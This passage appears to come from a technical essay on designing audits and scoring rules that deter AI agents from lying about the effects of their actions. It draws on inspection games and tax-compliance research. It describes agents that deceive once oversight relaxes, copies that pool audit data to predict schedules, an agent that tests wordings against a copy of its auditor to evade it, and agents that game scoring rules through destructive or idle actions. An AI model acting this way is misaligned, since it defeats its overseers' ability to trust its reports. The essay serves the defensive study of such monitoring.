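A clean record on small jobs is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it could gain much more by lying. Suppose the principal initially assigns an 80% probability to the agent being honest, 10% to it lying in half of its declarations, and 10% to it waiting to tell one valuable lie. Ten clean audits of routine jobs, with *d* = 0.8 and no false alarms, nearly rule out the habitual liar, which has a 0.6% chance of passing all ten. But the patient liar is as likely to pass as the honest agent, so its probability rises slightly, from 10% to 11%.

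The other reason for relaxing checks, that a trusted agent has more to lose, is sounder, but it can fail when the agent also has more to gain by lying. If trusted status is worth 200 to the agent, an agent caught lying loses the gain plus 290, instead of the gain plus 90. The audit rate needed to deter a lie worth 10 then falls from 0.125 to 0.042. But if the principal gives the agent access to the customer database, where a lie is worth 50, the required rate rises to 0.184. At a rate of 0.042, that lie would gain the agent 39 on average.

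Trust often gives agents more to gain from deception, because principals give wider permissions to agents with good records. Lukyanov finds that a larger gain from deception widens the range of reputations at which the principal needs to check. The audit rate should therefore depend on what an agent could gain by lying in a given declaration. A good record can lower that rate only to the extent that the agent has more to lose, and a minimum audit rate keeps it above zero.

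Wagner and Knoepfle illustrate the danger with Boeing's 737 MAX. In the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator began to let manufacturers certify more of their own work to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own. Competition from a new Airbus model had also put Boeing under pressure to develop the aircraft quickly, so oversight weakened just as cutting corners became more tempting. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight". One case cannot show how often this happens, and Boeing may not have been deliberately waiting for oversight to weaken.

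### Many copies of one model

Sixty copies of one model might each clean a different server and each tell the same lie once. At *p* = 0.05, each copy has a 95% chance of escaping an audit, but if audits always detect the lie, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one copy. The lie is a habit of the model even though each copy tells it only once, so the principal can respond by stopping all the copies.

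That helps only if some copies have yet to act. If all sixty act in the same minute, any finding comes too late. A principal can instead let three copies go first and audit all three before the other 57 start. If every copy tells the lie and each audit has an independent 80% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one audit finds it is over 99%.

Copies of a model do not always behave alike, since they have different instructions, tools and histories. Suppose 2% of a model's declarations are false, scattered at random. With *d* = 0.8, the auditor needs 186 randomly chosen audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. This number is practically the same whether the copies have made ten thousand declarations or ten million, so as the model's use grows, the auditor can learn about its general honesty by checking a much smaller share of its declarations.

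But a random sample gives almost no evidence about lies that the model tells only in rare circumstances, such as when it can delete the audit logs. The auditor has to sample those circumstances separately.

A false alarm about one copy also affects all the others. With *a* = 0.02, an auditor who runs 186 audits should expect three or four false alarms and has a 98% chance of at least one. A principal that stops every copy at the first finding would stop honest models nearly every time, so it needs a second, more careful check before it acts against the whole group.

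A copy that cares only about its own task loses nothing when the principal stops the others, so the threat of an audit deters such copies only if the honesty condition holds for each one individually. Copies that share a memory can also pool what they have seen of past audits and work out a regular audit schedule sooner than one agent could.

Random audits are easier to promise when there are many agents. Varas and colleagues point out that a principal can then commit to inspecting a certain fraction of them in every period. No agent knows whether it will be inspected, but anyone who can see the total number of inspections can check whether the principal kept its promise.

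## Whether the auditor will carry out the audits

On the server, deterring a lie worth 10 takes about 113 audits of "small effect" declarations, or 19 hours of an engineer's time. If the policy works, every declaration is honest and the engineer finds only false alarms. Skipping this week's audits would then save 19 hours and let no lie through, but agents that expect the engineer to skip them have no reason to be honest.

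*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article from Caltech, describes the same difficulty for the US tax authority. Suppose the authority promises to audit everyone who reports an income below some cutoff. People with high incomes then report at least the cutoff, so the authority audits only people who had no reason to lie. The audits bring in no money, yet the authority has to carry them out to keep everyone else from reporting less. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, call such promises "empty threats", because taxpayers can foresee that the authority will prefer to break them.

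### How much lying remains

Game theorists study this problem as the *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces it back to work on arms control in the 1960s. In the game's simplest form, the auditor announces no policy and audits only if it benefits from doing so, and agents know this.

Let *B* be the auditor's benefit from catching a lie, for instance because the principal can still restore the deleted files, and let *q* be the share of "small effect" declarations that are false. An audit costs *c* and catches a lie with probability *qd*, so it is worth doing if *qdB* is more than *c*. The auditor is indifferent when

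*q* = *c* / (*dB*).

With *c* = 2, *d* = 0.8 and *B* = 50, that share is 5%. If fewer declarations are false, the auditor stops auditing, and then every agent with something to gain starts lying. If more are false, the auditor checks everything, and agents no longer gain from lying. The only stable combination has 5% of declarations false and an audit rate of 0.125, at which an agent gains nothing on average from a lie.

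Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 agents have small jobs and 100 have large ones. About 47 of the 100 then falsely declare "small". The auditor carries out 118 audits at a total cost of 237 and catches between four and five lies, which are worth exactly as much to it. It misses the other 43 or so.

Graetz and colleagues add taxpayers who report honestly whatever the incentives. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 agents with large jobs on the server would ever lie. About 47 still do, because whether the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing depends only on the share of declarations that are false. If only 40 would ever lie, all 40 do so without risk, because just 4.3% of the "small" declarations are then false, too few to make auditing worthwhile. Training agents to be honest therefore reduces the number of lies only once fewer than about 47 are willing to lie, and at that point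 the audits stop.

A limited budget makes things worse. With at most 100 audits, the auditor cannot reach a rate of 0.125 even if everyone is honest, so all 100 agents with large jobs lie even though the auditor does every audit it can. In *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) likewise find that total noncompliance is the usual result when the budget is too small for the audits the authority would like to do.

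*Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) allows many levels of income instead of two. Caballé and Panadés (2002) explain in *Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* that the authority in this model chooses its audits after reading the returns, to maximize revenue. As in Border and Sobel's scheme, it audits low reports more often than high ones, but taxpayers no longer report honestly. In an earlier version, *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984), taxpayers understate their income, and those with higher incomes understate it by less. Since people with higher incomes still report more, an authority that knew the pattern could work out everyone's true income from the reports, but it would need an audit to collect the missing tax.

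### Why a larger penalty may not reduce lying

The formula for *q* does not contain the penalty *F*. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew the conclusion in the title. A harsher penalty makes each audit more frightening, so the auditor can deter agents with fewer audits, and it cuts back until lying is as attractive as before. On the server:

| Penalty *F* | Auditor's benefit *B* | Audit rate | Share of "small" declarations that are false |
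|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 0.125 | 5% |
| 190 | 50 | 0.0625 | 5% |
| 990 | 50 | 0.0125 | 5% |
| 90 | 100 | 0.125 | 2.5% |

Becker reached the opposite conclusion about penalties because he treated the probability of conviction as something society chooses and then sticks to. Tsebelis recommends changing the police's payoffs instead of the criminals', which on the server means raising *B* or lowering *c*.

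The result assumes, among other things, that the auditor gains nothing from a larger penalty. In the model of Graetz and colleagues, the tax authority collects the fine, so a larger fine makes auditing more profitable and reduces lying. If the auditor on the server received everything that a caught agent loses, *B* would be 100 at a penalty of 90 and 200 at a penalty of 190, and the share of false declarations would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%. In Boyer's *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* (2001), the insurer does not collect the penalty for fraud, and the size of the penalty has no effect on the best insurance contract. Suspending an AI agent brings the auditor no income either, so Tsebelis's version seems to fit the server better.

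The penalty must also be large enough for audits to deter anyone. At a penalty of 2, even an agent that is certain to be audited gains by lying, so all 100 agents with large jobs lie. Raising the penalty to 3 cuts the false share from 10% to 5%, but increases beyond 3 have no effect.

Finally, Tsebelis's argument requires both sides to have settled into the equilibrium. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) replaces calculating players with finite populations whose behaviour evolves, and the paradox disappears. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the game's payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. Tsebelis's argument is therefore best read as a warning that an auditor may respond to a harsher penalty by auditing less.

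### What commitment buys

An auditor that can commit to an audit rate in advance does much better at almost the same rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses "inspector leadership", an idea from Maschler's work in the 1960s. The inspector announces the probability of an inspection and cannot change it later. It picks the same probability as in the game without commitment, but the inspected party now obeys the law. At exactly that probability, the inspected party is indifferent between obeying the law and breaking it, but the inspector could always make obeying the better choice by announcing a slightly higher probability.

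On the server, the committed auditor loses 225 units by carrying out 113 audits, and no agents lie. Without commitment, the auditor breaks even on the audits, but 47 agents lie. Commitment is therefore worthwhile if the average lie does more than about 5 units of damage.

In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the party being inspected can count them. Suppose an agent works for four nights, the auditor has one audit, and an agent that is caught loses as much as it would have gained. The auditor's best schedule puts the audit on each of the first three nights with probability 0.2 and on the last with probability 0.4. The agent can behave until it sees the audit and then misbehave without risk, so it has a 60% chance of getting at least one night when it can't be caught. Deciding at random whether to audit each declaration, independently of the others,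 avoids this because the agent can still be audited again after the first audit.

Binding an auditor to its audit policy may add little where enforcement already works fairly well. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, fitted a model to audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. They estimate that a binding policy would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because INPS was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum.

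A principal may be able to commit to some of its future actions but not others. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, considers a regulator that sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how cleanly the firm can produce. The regulator can pay for an inspection to find out, and the firm can refuse to operate if the limit is too strict. Ahmadzadeh distinguishes the regulator's commitments about inspections from its commitments about the limits it sets afterwards.

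With both commitments, the regulator inspects some firms at random and rewards the honest ones with a laxer limit than uninspected firms get. The regulator would find it hard to make this promise credible, because once it knows the truth, it would rather set a stricter limit.

If the regulator can commit only to limits, it can still make itself inspect. It announces that any firm whose report calls for an inspection will face an impossibly strict limit unless the inspection takes place. Skipping the inspection would then drive the firm away and leave the regulator with nothing, so it inspects. This achieves as much as the best policy that doesn't use random inspections. Committing only to inspections never does better and sometimes does worse, because the regulator may have to inspect firms that it would rather exclude.

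If the harness on the server's slow approval route refuses to run a "large effect" action without a reviewer's signature, a principal that neglects its reviews delays its own work. Audits done after the action don't create this pressure, but the principal can add it by programming the harness to stop giving fast approvals while any audit is overdue.

### Binding the auditor with software

Ahmadzadeh points out that random inspections are especially hard to enforce, since an outsider who sees no inspection cannot tell whether the regulator cheated or the draw came out that way. Von Stengel's inspector solves this with a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities others can verify. Software can do the same for an audit rate of one in eight:

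1. At midnight, the harness closes the day's list of declarations and publishes a hash of the list, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. A source that neither the agent nor the auditor controls, such as a national lottery, then produces a number.
3. A program combines this number with the serial number of each "small effect" declaration and computes a hash of the result. It selects the declaration if the hash falls in the lowest eighth of the possible values.
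4. The auditor files a finding for every selected declaration by a fixed deadline.

Anyone with the list can repeat the third step and see which findings are missing, so the auditor cannot quietly drop an inconvenient case. The agent cannot predict the draw when it declares what it will do. The harness has to keep the evidence for every declaration until the draw.

An automatic check that takes little effort can be run on every case, so there is no need to draw cases at random. According to the Caltech article, the US tax authority came closest to committing itself to audits when its computers matched tax returns against employers' reports, because everyone knew that a discrepancy would lead to an audit. However, Graetz and colleagues cite figures for 1979 in which the matching program found 9.4 million cases of under-reporting and the authority investigated only 3.6 million, although the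 investigations brought in about ten times what they cost. A harness that compares every declaration with the changed files could leave a similar backlog if a person has to decide what each mismatch means. The deadline should therefore cover that decision as well as the check.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A public draw can show that the auditor filed a finding, but not that it looked at the evidence. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed four things:

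- They assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent teams measured the pollution again at some plants soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these second measurements.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The experiment changed only the auditing, but plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The changes to auditing were mostly introduced together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

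Most of the old audits took place, so a rule based only on the number of audits would have revealed few problems. On the server, a company that sells an agent and picks the auditor that certifies its declarations is the equivalent of a plant.

### Paying for violations

Paying auditors for each violation they find would make them look harder, but Di Porto and colleagues explain why this conflicts with the best audit policy. If a policy deters lying among low reports, any remaining cheating is among the reports it doesn't audit. Auditors paid for the evasion they find will audit those reports instead. If auditing takes effort, auditors who get no reward won't audit at all.

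An auditor paid only for findings would also earn money from false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05 and all agents are honest, 113 audits produce between five and six findings on average, all of them wrong. These findings would be the auditor's only source of income, so it would have a reason to produce more. It would also prefer to audit declarations with numerical forecasts, which honest agents often miss, rather than declarations such as "temporary files only".

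Paying auditors for what they find can be reasonable. Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2015), in *Optimal Performance Reward, Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, derive that the best pay for tax inspectors whose effort nobody can observe depends on the evasion they discover. Di Porto and colleagues show that a flat reward for each cheater caught can work better than a share of the evaded tax. The Italian data were consistent with inspectors trying to catch as many cheaters as possible, and the modest 5% loss suggests that the distortion there was tolerable.

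### Planting false declarations

A principal can instead slip declarations it knows to be false in among those the auditor checks, and pay the auditor for finding them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

Planted cases also solve the inspection game. The auditor on the server has a reason to look only if at least 5% of the declarations it receives are false, and planted cases count toward that 5%. If the principal adds six planted cases to the 113 selected declarations and pays the auditor 50 for each one it finds, the auditor has a reason to check carefully even when every agent is honest. The principal pays out about 240 per batch, roughly what the auditor's work costs.

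The planted cases need matching file records as well as plausible wording, so that the auditor cannot recognize them. The principal should also add declarations it knows are true and deduct pay for each one the auditor flags. Otherwise, an auditor could collect every reward by flagging everything. Gujarat's second measurements served the same purpose by rewarding accuracy in both directions.

The principal can also use the results to estimate *d* and *a*. If an auditor finds 80 of 100 planted lies, its true detection probability for such lies is probably between 71% and 87%. The estimate does not cover kinds of lie that the principal did not think to plant.

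### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor can be so cheap that the auditor's reluctance to audit hardly matters. If a language model can check a declaration for 0.02 instead of 2, auditing is worth its cost when at least one declaration in 2,000 is false, and the principal can have every declaration checked. The principal can also keep the model's instructions fixed, publish which version it uses, and rerun the same planted cases after every change, whereas a human auditor would remember them.

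An AI auditor's training and instructions take the place of pay. A model trained to report violations, with no penalty for false alarms, may flag too much for the same reason as an auditor on commission. Dai and colleagues tested two AI readers on altered logs, and the one that caught more alterations also flagged 42% of the unaltered records, against 5% for the other. If each did as well on declarations as on logs, the principal would need almost the same audit rate with either, 0.21 or 0.22, to deter a lie worth 10 at a penalty of 90. But the reader that catches more would be a much worse choice, because an honest agent would lose an average of 8 per declaration with it and 1 with the other.

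The conflict of interest in Gujarat could be worse with AI auditors, because a company that chooses its own auditor can try dozens of models and instructions in an afternoon and keep the most lenient combination. An outside party should choose the auditor, or at least control the planted cases.

An auditor that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. The agent that deleted a developer's live files through Windows pointers apparently believed that it was deleting a test copy, and an auditor running on the same model could read the commands and reach the same conclusion. Adding a second copy of the auditor may not help. If two auditors each miss 20% of false declarations, only 4% get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when they always miss the same ones.

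Sharing a model with the auditor also helps an agent that means to deceive. If the agent can run a copy of the auditor, it can test different wordings of its declaration before filing one. If each wording has an independent 20% chance of getting past the auditor, an agent that tries ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works. The principal can make this harder by keeping the auditor's instructions secret and choosing the auditor at random from several different models after the agent has filed its declaration.

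Different models may make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. A program that compares file records does not depend on what the agent believes a folder contains, so the principal should use such programs wherever a declaration is specific enough to check this way. For other declarations, the principal can test the auditor by planting false declarations that the agent's own model made in the past and that file records exposed. If the auditor catches a smaller share of these than of lies that people invented, the principal should use the lower figure for *d* when it sets the audit rate.

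## Declarations of uncertain effects

An agent may sincerely forecast that it will delete 350 to 450 files and still be wrong one time in twenty. If any mismatch carries a penalty of 90 and one declaration in eight is audited, an honest agent's expected penalty is 0.56 per declaration. It can avoid nearly all of this penalty by declaring 300 to 500, which would be wrong about one time in 10,000 if the number of deleted files follows a bell curve. Under a flat penalty, agents therefore learn to declare ranges so wide that they are of little use to the principal.

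The principal can discourage needlessly wide ranges by penalizing width. Suppose that in each audit it deducts 1 point for every file of width and 40 points for every file by which the actual number falls outside the range. Raising the upper end by one file loses the agent 1 point but saves it 40 if the actual number is above the old upper end. The agent therefore does best to raise the upper end until the chance of a higher number is 1 in 40. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the agent declares 350 to 450.

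### Scoring a declared probability

Other declarations concern a yes-or-no effect, such as whether the command will delete only temporary files. The agent can declare a probability for the effect, and the principal can use a formula called a *scoring rule* to pay or charge the agent. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the agent its highest expected payment, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives it a lower expected payment.

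The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule. Let *r* be the declared probability, and let *x* be 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it does not. The agent loses (*r* − *x*)². If the true probability is *q*, its expected loss is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²
= (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The declaration affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the truth is the best declaration. (This is also the score that *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* applies to influence ratings.)

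Suppose the true chance that the agent deletes only temporary files is 0.9. Declaring 0.9 costs it 0.09 on average, and declaring 1.0 costs 0.10. The exaggeration costs only 0.01 more, and if the principal audits 10% of declarations, only 0.001 more. To deter an exaggeration worth 1 to the agent, the principal has to multiply all the losses by 1,000. In general, deterring an exaggeration of size *e* that gains *G* requires a scale of at least *G*/(*pe*²), so halving the exaggeration quadruples the scale:

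| True probability, when the agent could declare 1.0 | Scale needed to deter a gain of 1 | Average loss of an honest agent per declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 111 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 19 |

Deterring small exaggerations therefore requires large penalties, which also fall on honest agents. In the third row, an honest agent loses on average nine times what the exaggeration is worth. A fixed payment per declaration could offset this loss without changing which declaration is best for the agent. But if the agent can lose at most 400, the principal cannot use a scale of 1,000.

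A sharp threshold for fast approval makes this worse. If the principal approves everything declared at 0.95 or above, an agent with a true probability of 0.94 needs to exaggerate by only 0.01, and deterring a gain of 1 then requires a scale of 100,000. It is better if the treatment improves gradually as the declared probability rises. If the value of approval to the agent rises steadily by 10 as the declared probability goes from 0 to 1, then with a scale of 1,000 and 10% audits the agent exaggerates by 0.05. The exaggeration is the same at every true probability up to 0.95, so a principal that knows what approval is worth to the agent can subtract it from the declared probability.

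The principal could also remove the agent's interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses experts who care what the principal does with their forecast. Its solution, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, is to compensate the expert when the forecast leads to a decision the expert likes less. On the server, the principal would pay agents for the delay on the slow route, so it would again need to know how much they dislike waiting.

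Another option is the logarithmic rule, under which the agent loses −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. This rule punishes false certainty much more harshly. Suppose the agent may declare anything from 0.01 to 0.99, and its true probability is 0.9. To deter it from declaring 0.99 for a gain of 1, the loss if the effect fails to occur must be about 1,200 under the quadratic rule but only about 320 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule is therefore more effective when the possible penalty is limited.

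All proper scoring rules depend on the auditor seeing the outcome correctly. If audits miss one harmful deletion in five, an agent with a true probability of 0.9 of making no harmful deletion does best to declare 0.92, the probability that the auditor will find nothing wrong.

### What outcomes reveal about a probability

A single outcome cannot refute a declared probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent declares a 0.9 probability of success, and the principal thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.8. One failure would raise the principal's credence in 0.8 from 50% to 67%, and one success would instead lower it to 47%.

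Many outcomes can test a declared probability much better than one can. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, it takes about 130 audits to distinguish a true success rate of 0.9 from 0.8, and about 290 to distinguish 0.95 from 0.9. If 10% of declarations are audited, the second comparison needs about 2,900 declarations. Only a claim of certainty is easy to refute. If the agent always declares 1.0 and the true rate is 0.9, 29 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

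An agent is *calibrated* if the effects it declares with probability 0.9 happen 90% of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. A calibrated agent can still be uninformative. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while the other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but under the quadratic scoring rule the first has an average loss of 0 and the second has 0.25.

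Suppose half of the server's clean-ups are certain to be harmless and the other half have a 0.8 chance of being harmless. An agent that declares a 0.9 chance every time is calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer choose which clean-ups to examine. Its average quadratic loss is 0.09, against 0.08 for an agent that correctly declares 1.0 for the first half and 0.8 for the second. The quadratic rule therefore favours the informative agent by only 0.01.

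### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing anything about what it forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of outcomes. If the forecaster never randomizes, Nature can always make its forecasts badly wrong, for example by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster that randomizes can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the sequence.

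*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a simple test that a forecaster can pass without even randomizing. The test checks only whether the average forecast is close to the share of successes. The forecaster first declares 0.5, then declares 1 whenever its average so far is below the share of successes and 0 whenever it is above. After 100 declarations, its average is within 0.005 of the true share, whatever the outcomes were.

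They then prove that stricter tests have the same weakness. Their result concerns any test with two properties:

- It rarely rejects a forecaster who states the true probabilities.
- It uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts the forecaster actually made.

A forecaster that knows the test can pass it without any knowledge of the subject, almost as reliably as an expert who knows the truth. More data does not prevent this. Shmaya (2008) proves a related result.

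The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, Nature, which chooses outcomes to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, it could pass by stating them. A standard theorem about such games then implies that a single random strategy does almost as well against every possible sequence of outcomes.

Larger penalties do not screen out ignorant forecasters either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays forecasters in advance and punishes those who later fail the test. Any terms that attract every informed expert also attract an ignorant one, even one who judges the contract by its worst case.

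One way around the result is for the tester to demand a complete theory, which states in advance what the forecaster would predict after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. An AI model with fixed weights comes close to being a complete theory, because the principal can ask a copy what it would declare after any invented history.

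Keeping the test secret also helps, because no single strategy passes every test of this kind. Olszewski and Sandroni also note that their result does not cover cases where the true probability is known never to be near 0.5. Many computer commands may be like this, because they almost always work or almost always fail. If the outcomes follow a simple pattern, such as the same failure rate every night, the principal can learn it from the data without asking the agent.

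The principal can also score each declaration instead of setting a pass-or-fail test. The trick in the simple example amounts to predicting that the last outcome will repeat. If 90% of clean-ups are harmless, in random order, the trick has an average quadratic loss of about 0.18, twice that of an agent that always declares 0.9.

### When the forecaster chooses the action

The clean-up agent chooses the command as well as forecasting its effect, so a proper scoring rule also rewards it for choosing a command whose effect is easy to predict.

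This follows from the shape of the expected score. For any fixed declaration, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability *q*, because it is an average of two fixed scores. An honest forecaster gets the highest line at each *q*, and these highest points form a convex curve, one that bends upwards. Such a curve is highest at one of its ends, where the outcome is certain. Chen and colleagues restate a theorem that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve of this kind, so switching to another proper rule does not remove the problem.

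Under the quadratic rule, the honest agent's expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*). Suppose it declares the probability that its action will free enough disk space:

| Action | Probability of freeing enough space | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the temporary files | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Delete everything on the disk | 1 | 0 |

With a scale of 1,000 and 10% audits, the agent gains 21 per job by doing nothing or by wiping the disk. The large scale that deters small exaggerations also gives the agent a strong incentive to choose the wrong action.

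Leaving the choice to the principal does not solve this, because the agent can steer it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in whichever of solar and wind energy is more likely to make a profit. Earlier forecasts put the chances at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving on earlier forecasts, but only for forecasts about the investment it makes. An honest report would lead the company to choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because the wind forecast did not improve. If the expert instead falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9.

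An agent can also act so as to make its forecast come true. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, describe earlier work on this problem, in which a worker might deliberately delay a project to finish on the predicted date. Their own model concerns a worker who forecasts when she will take a photo, by day or at night. Her best time depends on the weather, which has a 70% chance of being sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy:

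| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her of working by day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to her of working at night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Oka and colleagues prove that strictly proper rules, and only those, guarantee that such a worker will make a forecast she then wants to fulfil, if she calculates correctly. With a small reward, she declares a 90% chance of working by day and works at night only if it rains. But under one of their rules, once the maximum reward exceeds about 8.5, she does better to declare that she will certainly work by day and then do so even in the rain. This commitment may suit a requester who needs to plan, but it would be harmful on the server, where an agent that discovers live data in a "temporary" directory should abandon its forecast.

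### Forecasts that change the outcome

A declaration can affect the outcome even if the agent does nothing further. Suppose an agent forecasts the probability that a nightly job will finish without a fault. When the forecast is high, operators keep other programs off the server, which makes a fault less likely. If the agent declares 0.7, the true probability is also 0.7. Each 0.1 it adds to the declaration raises the true probability by 0.025.

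The honest declaration of 0.7 has an expected quadratic loss of 0.21. Declaring 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.725 and lowers the expected loss to 0.205. The agent therefore scores best by making a forecast it knows to be wrong, because that forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the usual case under mild assumptions. For yes-or-no outcomes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probabilities as the principal likes. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness when there are three or more outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule,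 the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

There may also be several honest forecasts. In one example, a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers react in a way that would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. The quadratic scoring rule gives the forecaster the same expected loss of 0.09 for 10% and 90%, so a forecaster choosing between these two has no reason under the rule to avoid the run.

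In other cases no forecast is accurate, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. A high forecast then triggers distancing, which prevents the cases, while a lower forecast lets them happen. The solution is to forecast separately what will happen with distancing and without it. On the server, an agent should likewise declare what will happen if the reviewer approves the command, since a warning that leads to a refusal would otherwise look like a false alarm. But forecasting each option separately also lets the agent steer the reviewer's decision, as the solar and wind example shows.

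### Scoring rules for agents that influence the action

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a market of forecasters, the principal can remove the incentive to steer only if every action has some chance of being chosen, because forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an action that will never happen. The principal must also divide the score by the probability it had given to the action it took. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

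Suppose the harness runs the best-looking of three commands with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. It multiplies the score by 100 whenever it runs one of the unlikely commands. Each forecast then counts equally on average, whichever command looks best. But if one of the unlikely commands would wipe the disk, the harness will wipe it one time in a hundred. The multiplier also makes the largest possible scoring loss 100 times larger. Running the unlikely commands on a test copy would avoid the damage, but an agent that draws up the list itself can still fill it with predictable commands.

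A principal that audits confident declarations more often gives agents a reason to understate their confidence. The same division removes that reason. If the principal divides each score by the probability of the audit, it can use any audit rates above zero.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* instead gives the agent a stake in the result. Suppose a clean-up is worth between 0 and 10 to the principal, who offers the agent shares that each pay that value. The first share costs 1, the second 2, and so on. An agent that expects a value of 7.5 buys seven shares and makes an average profit of 24.5. If it can find a command worth 8.5 on average, it buys eight and makes 32. The agent therefore profits most by choosing the best command, and the number of shares it buys shows how good it expects the result to be.

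Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule that always encourages the best recommendation can also strictly reward honesty about anything except the outcome's expected value. The shares would not reveal, for example, whether a clean-up with an expected value of 7.5 is safe or has a small chance of destroying the customer records. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a payment based on the principal's utility can also elicit accurate forecasts. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's result implies that no single scale can work for every set of beliefs, because a reward for accuracy can outweigh a small enough difference in value between two actions.

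The principal also has to measure the value of the result, ideally compared with what would have happened without the action. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) objects that it is often hard to specify what a principal wants, and that an action might change the principal's preferences or its ability to report them honestly.

Developers can use such a rule in training when success is easy to define. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions and state its confidence *r*. With *x* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

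*x* − (*r* − *x*)² = 2*rx* − *r*².

The right-hand side has the form of Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule, with the model buying 2*r* shares in a correct answer at a total price of *r*². An honest model's average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it also has a reason to give its best answer. The logarithmic rule would not work here because a model with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, but could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

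On questions like those used in training, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. The two models were about equally accurate. On other sets of questions, the gaps grew to 0.21 and 0.46, so a principal should not assume that a model calibrated on one kind of task will be calibrated on another.

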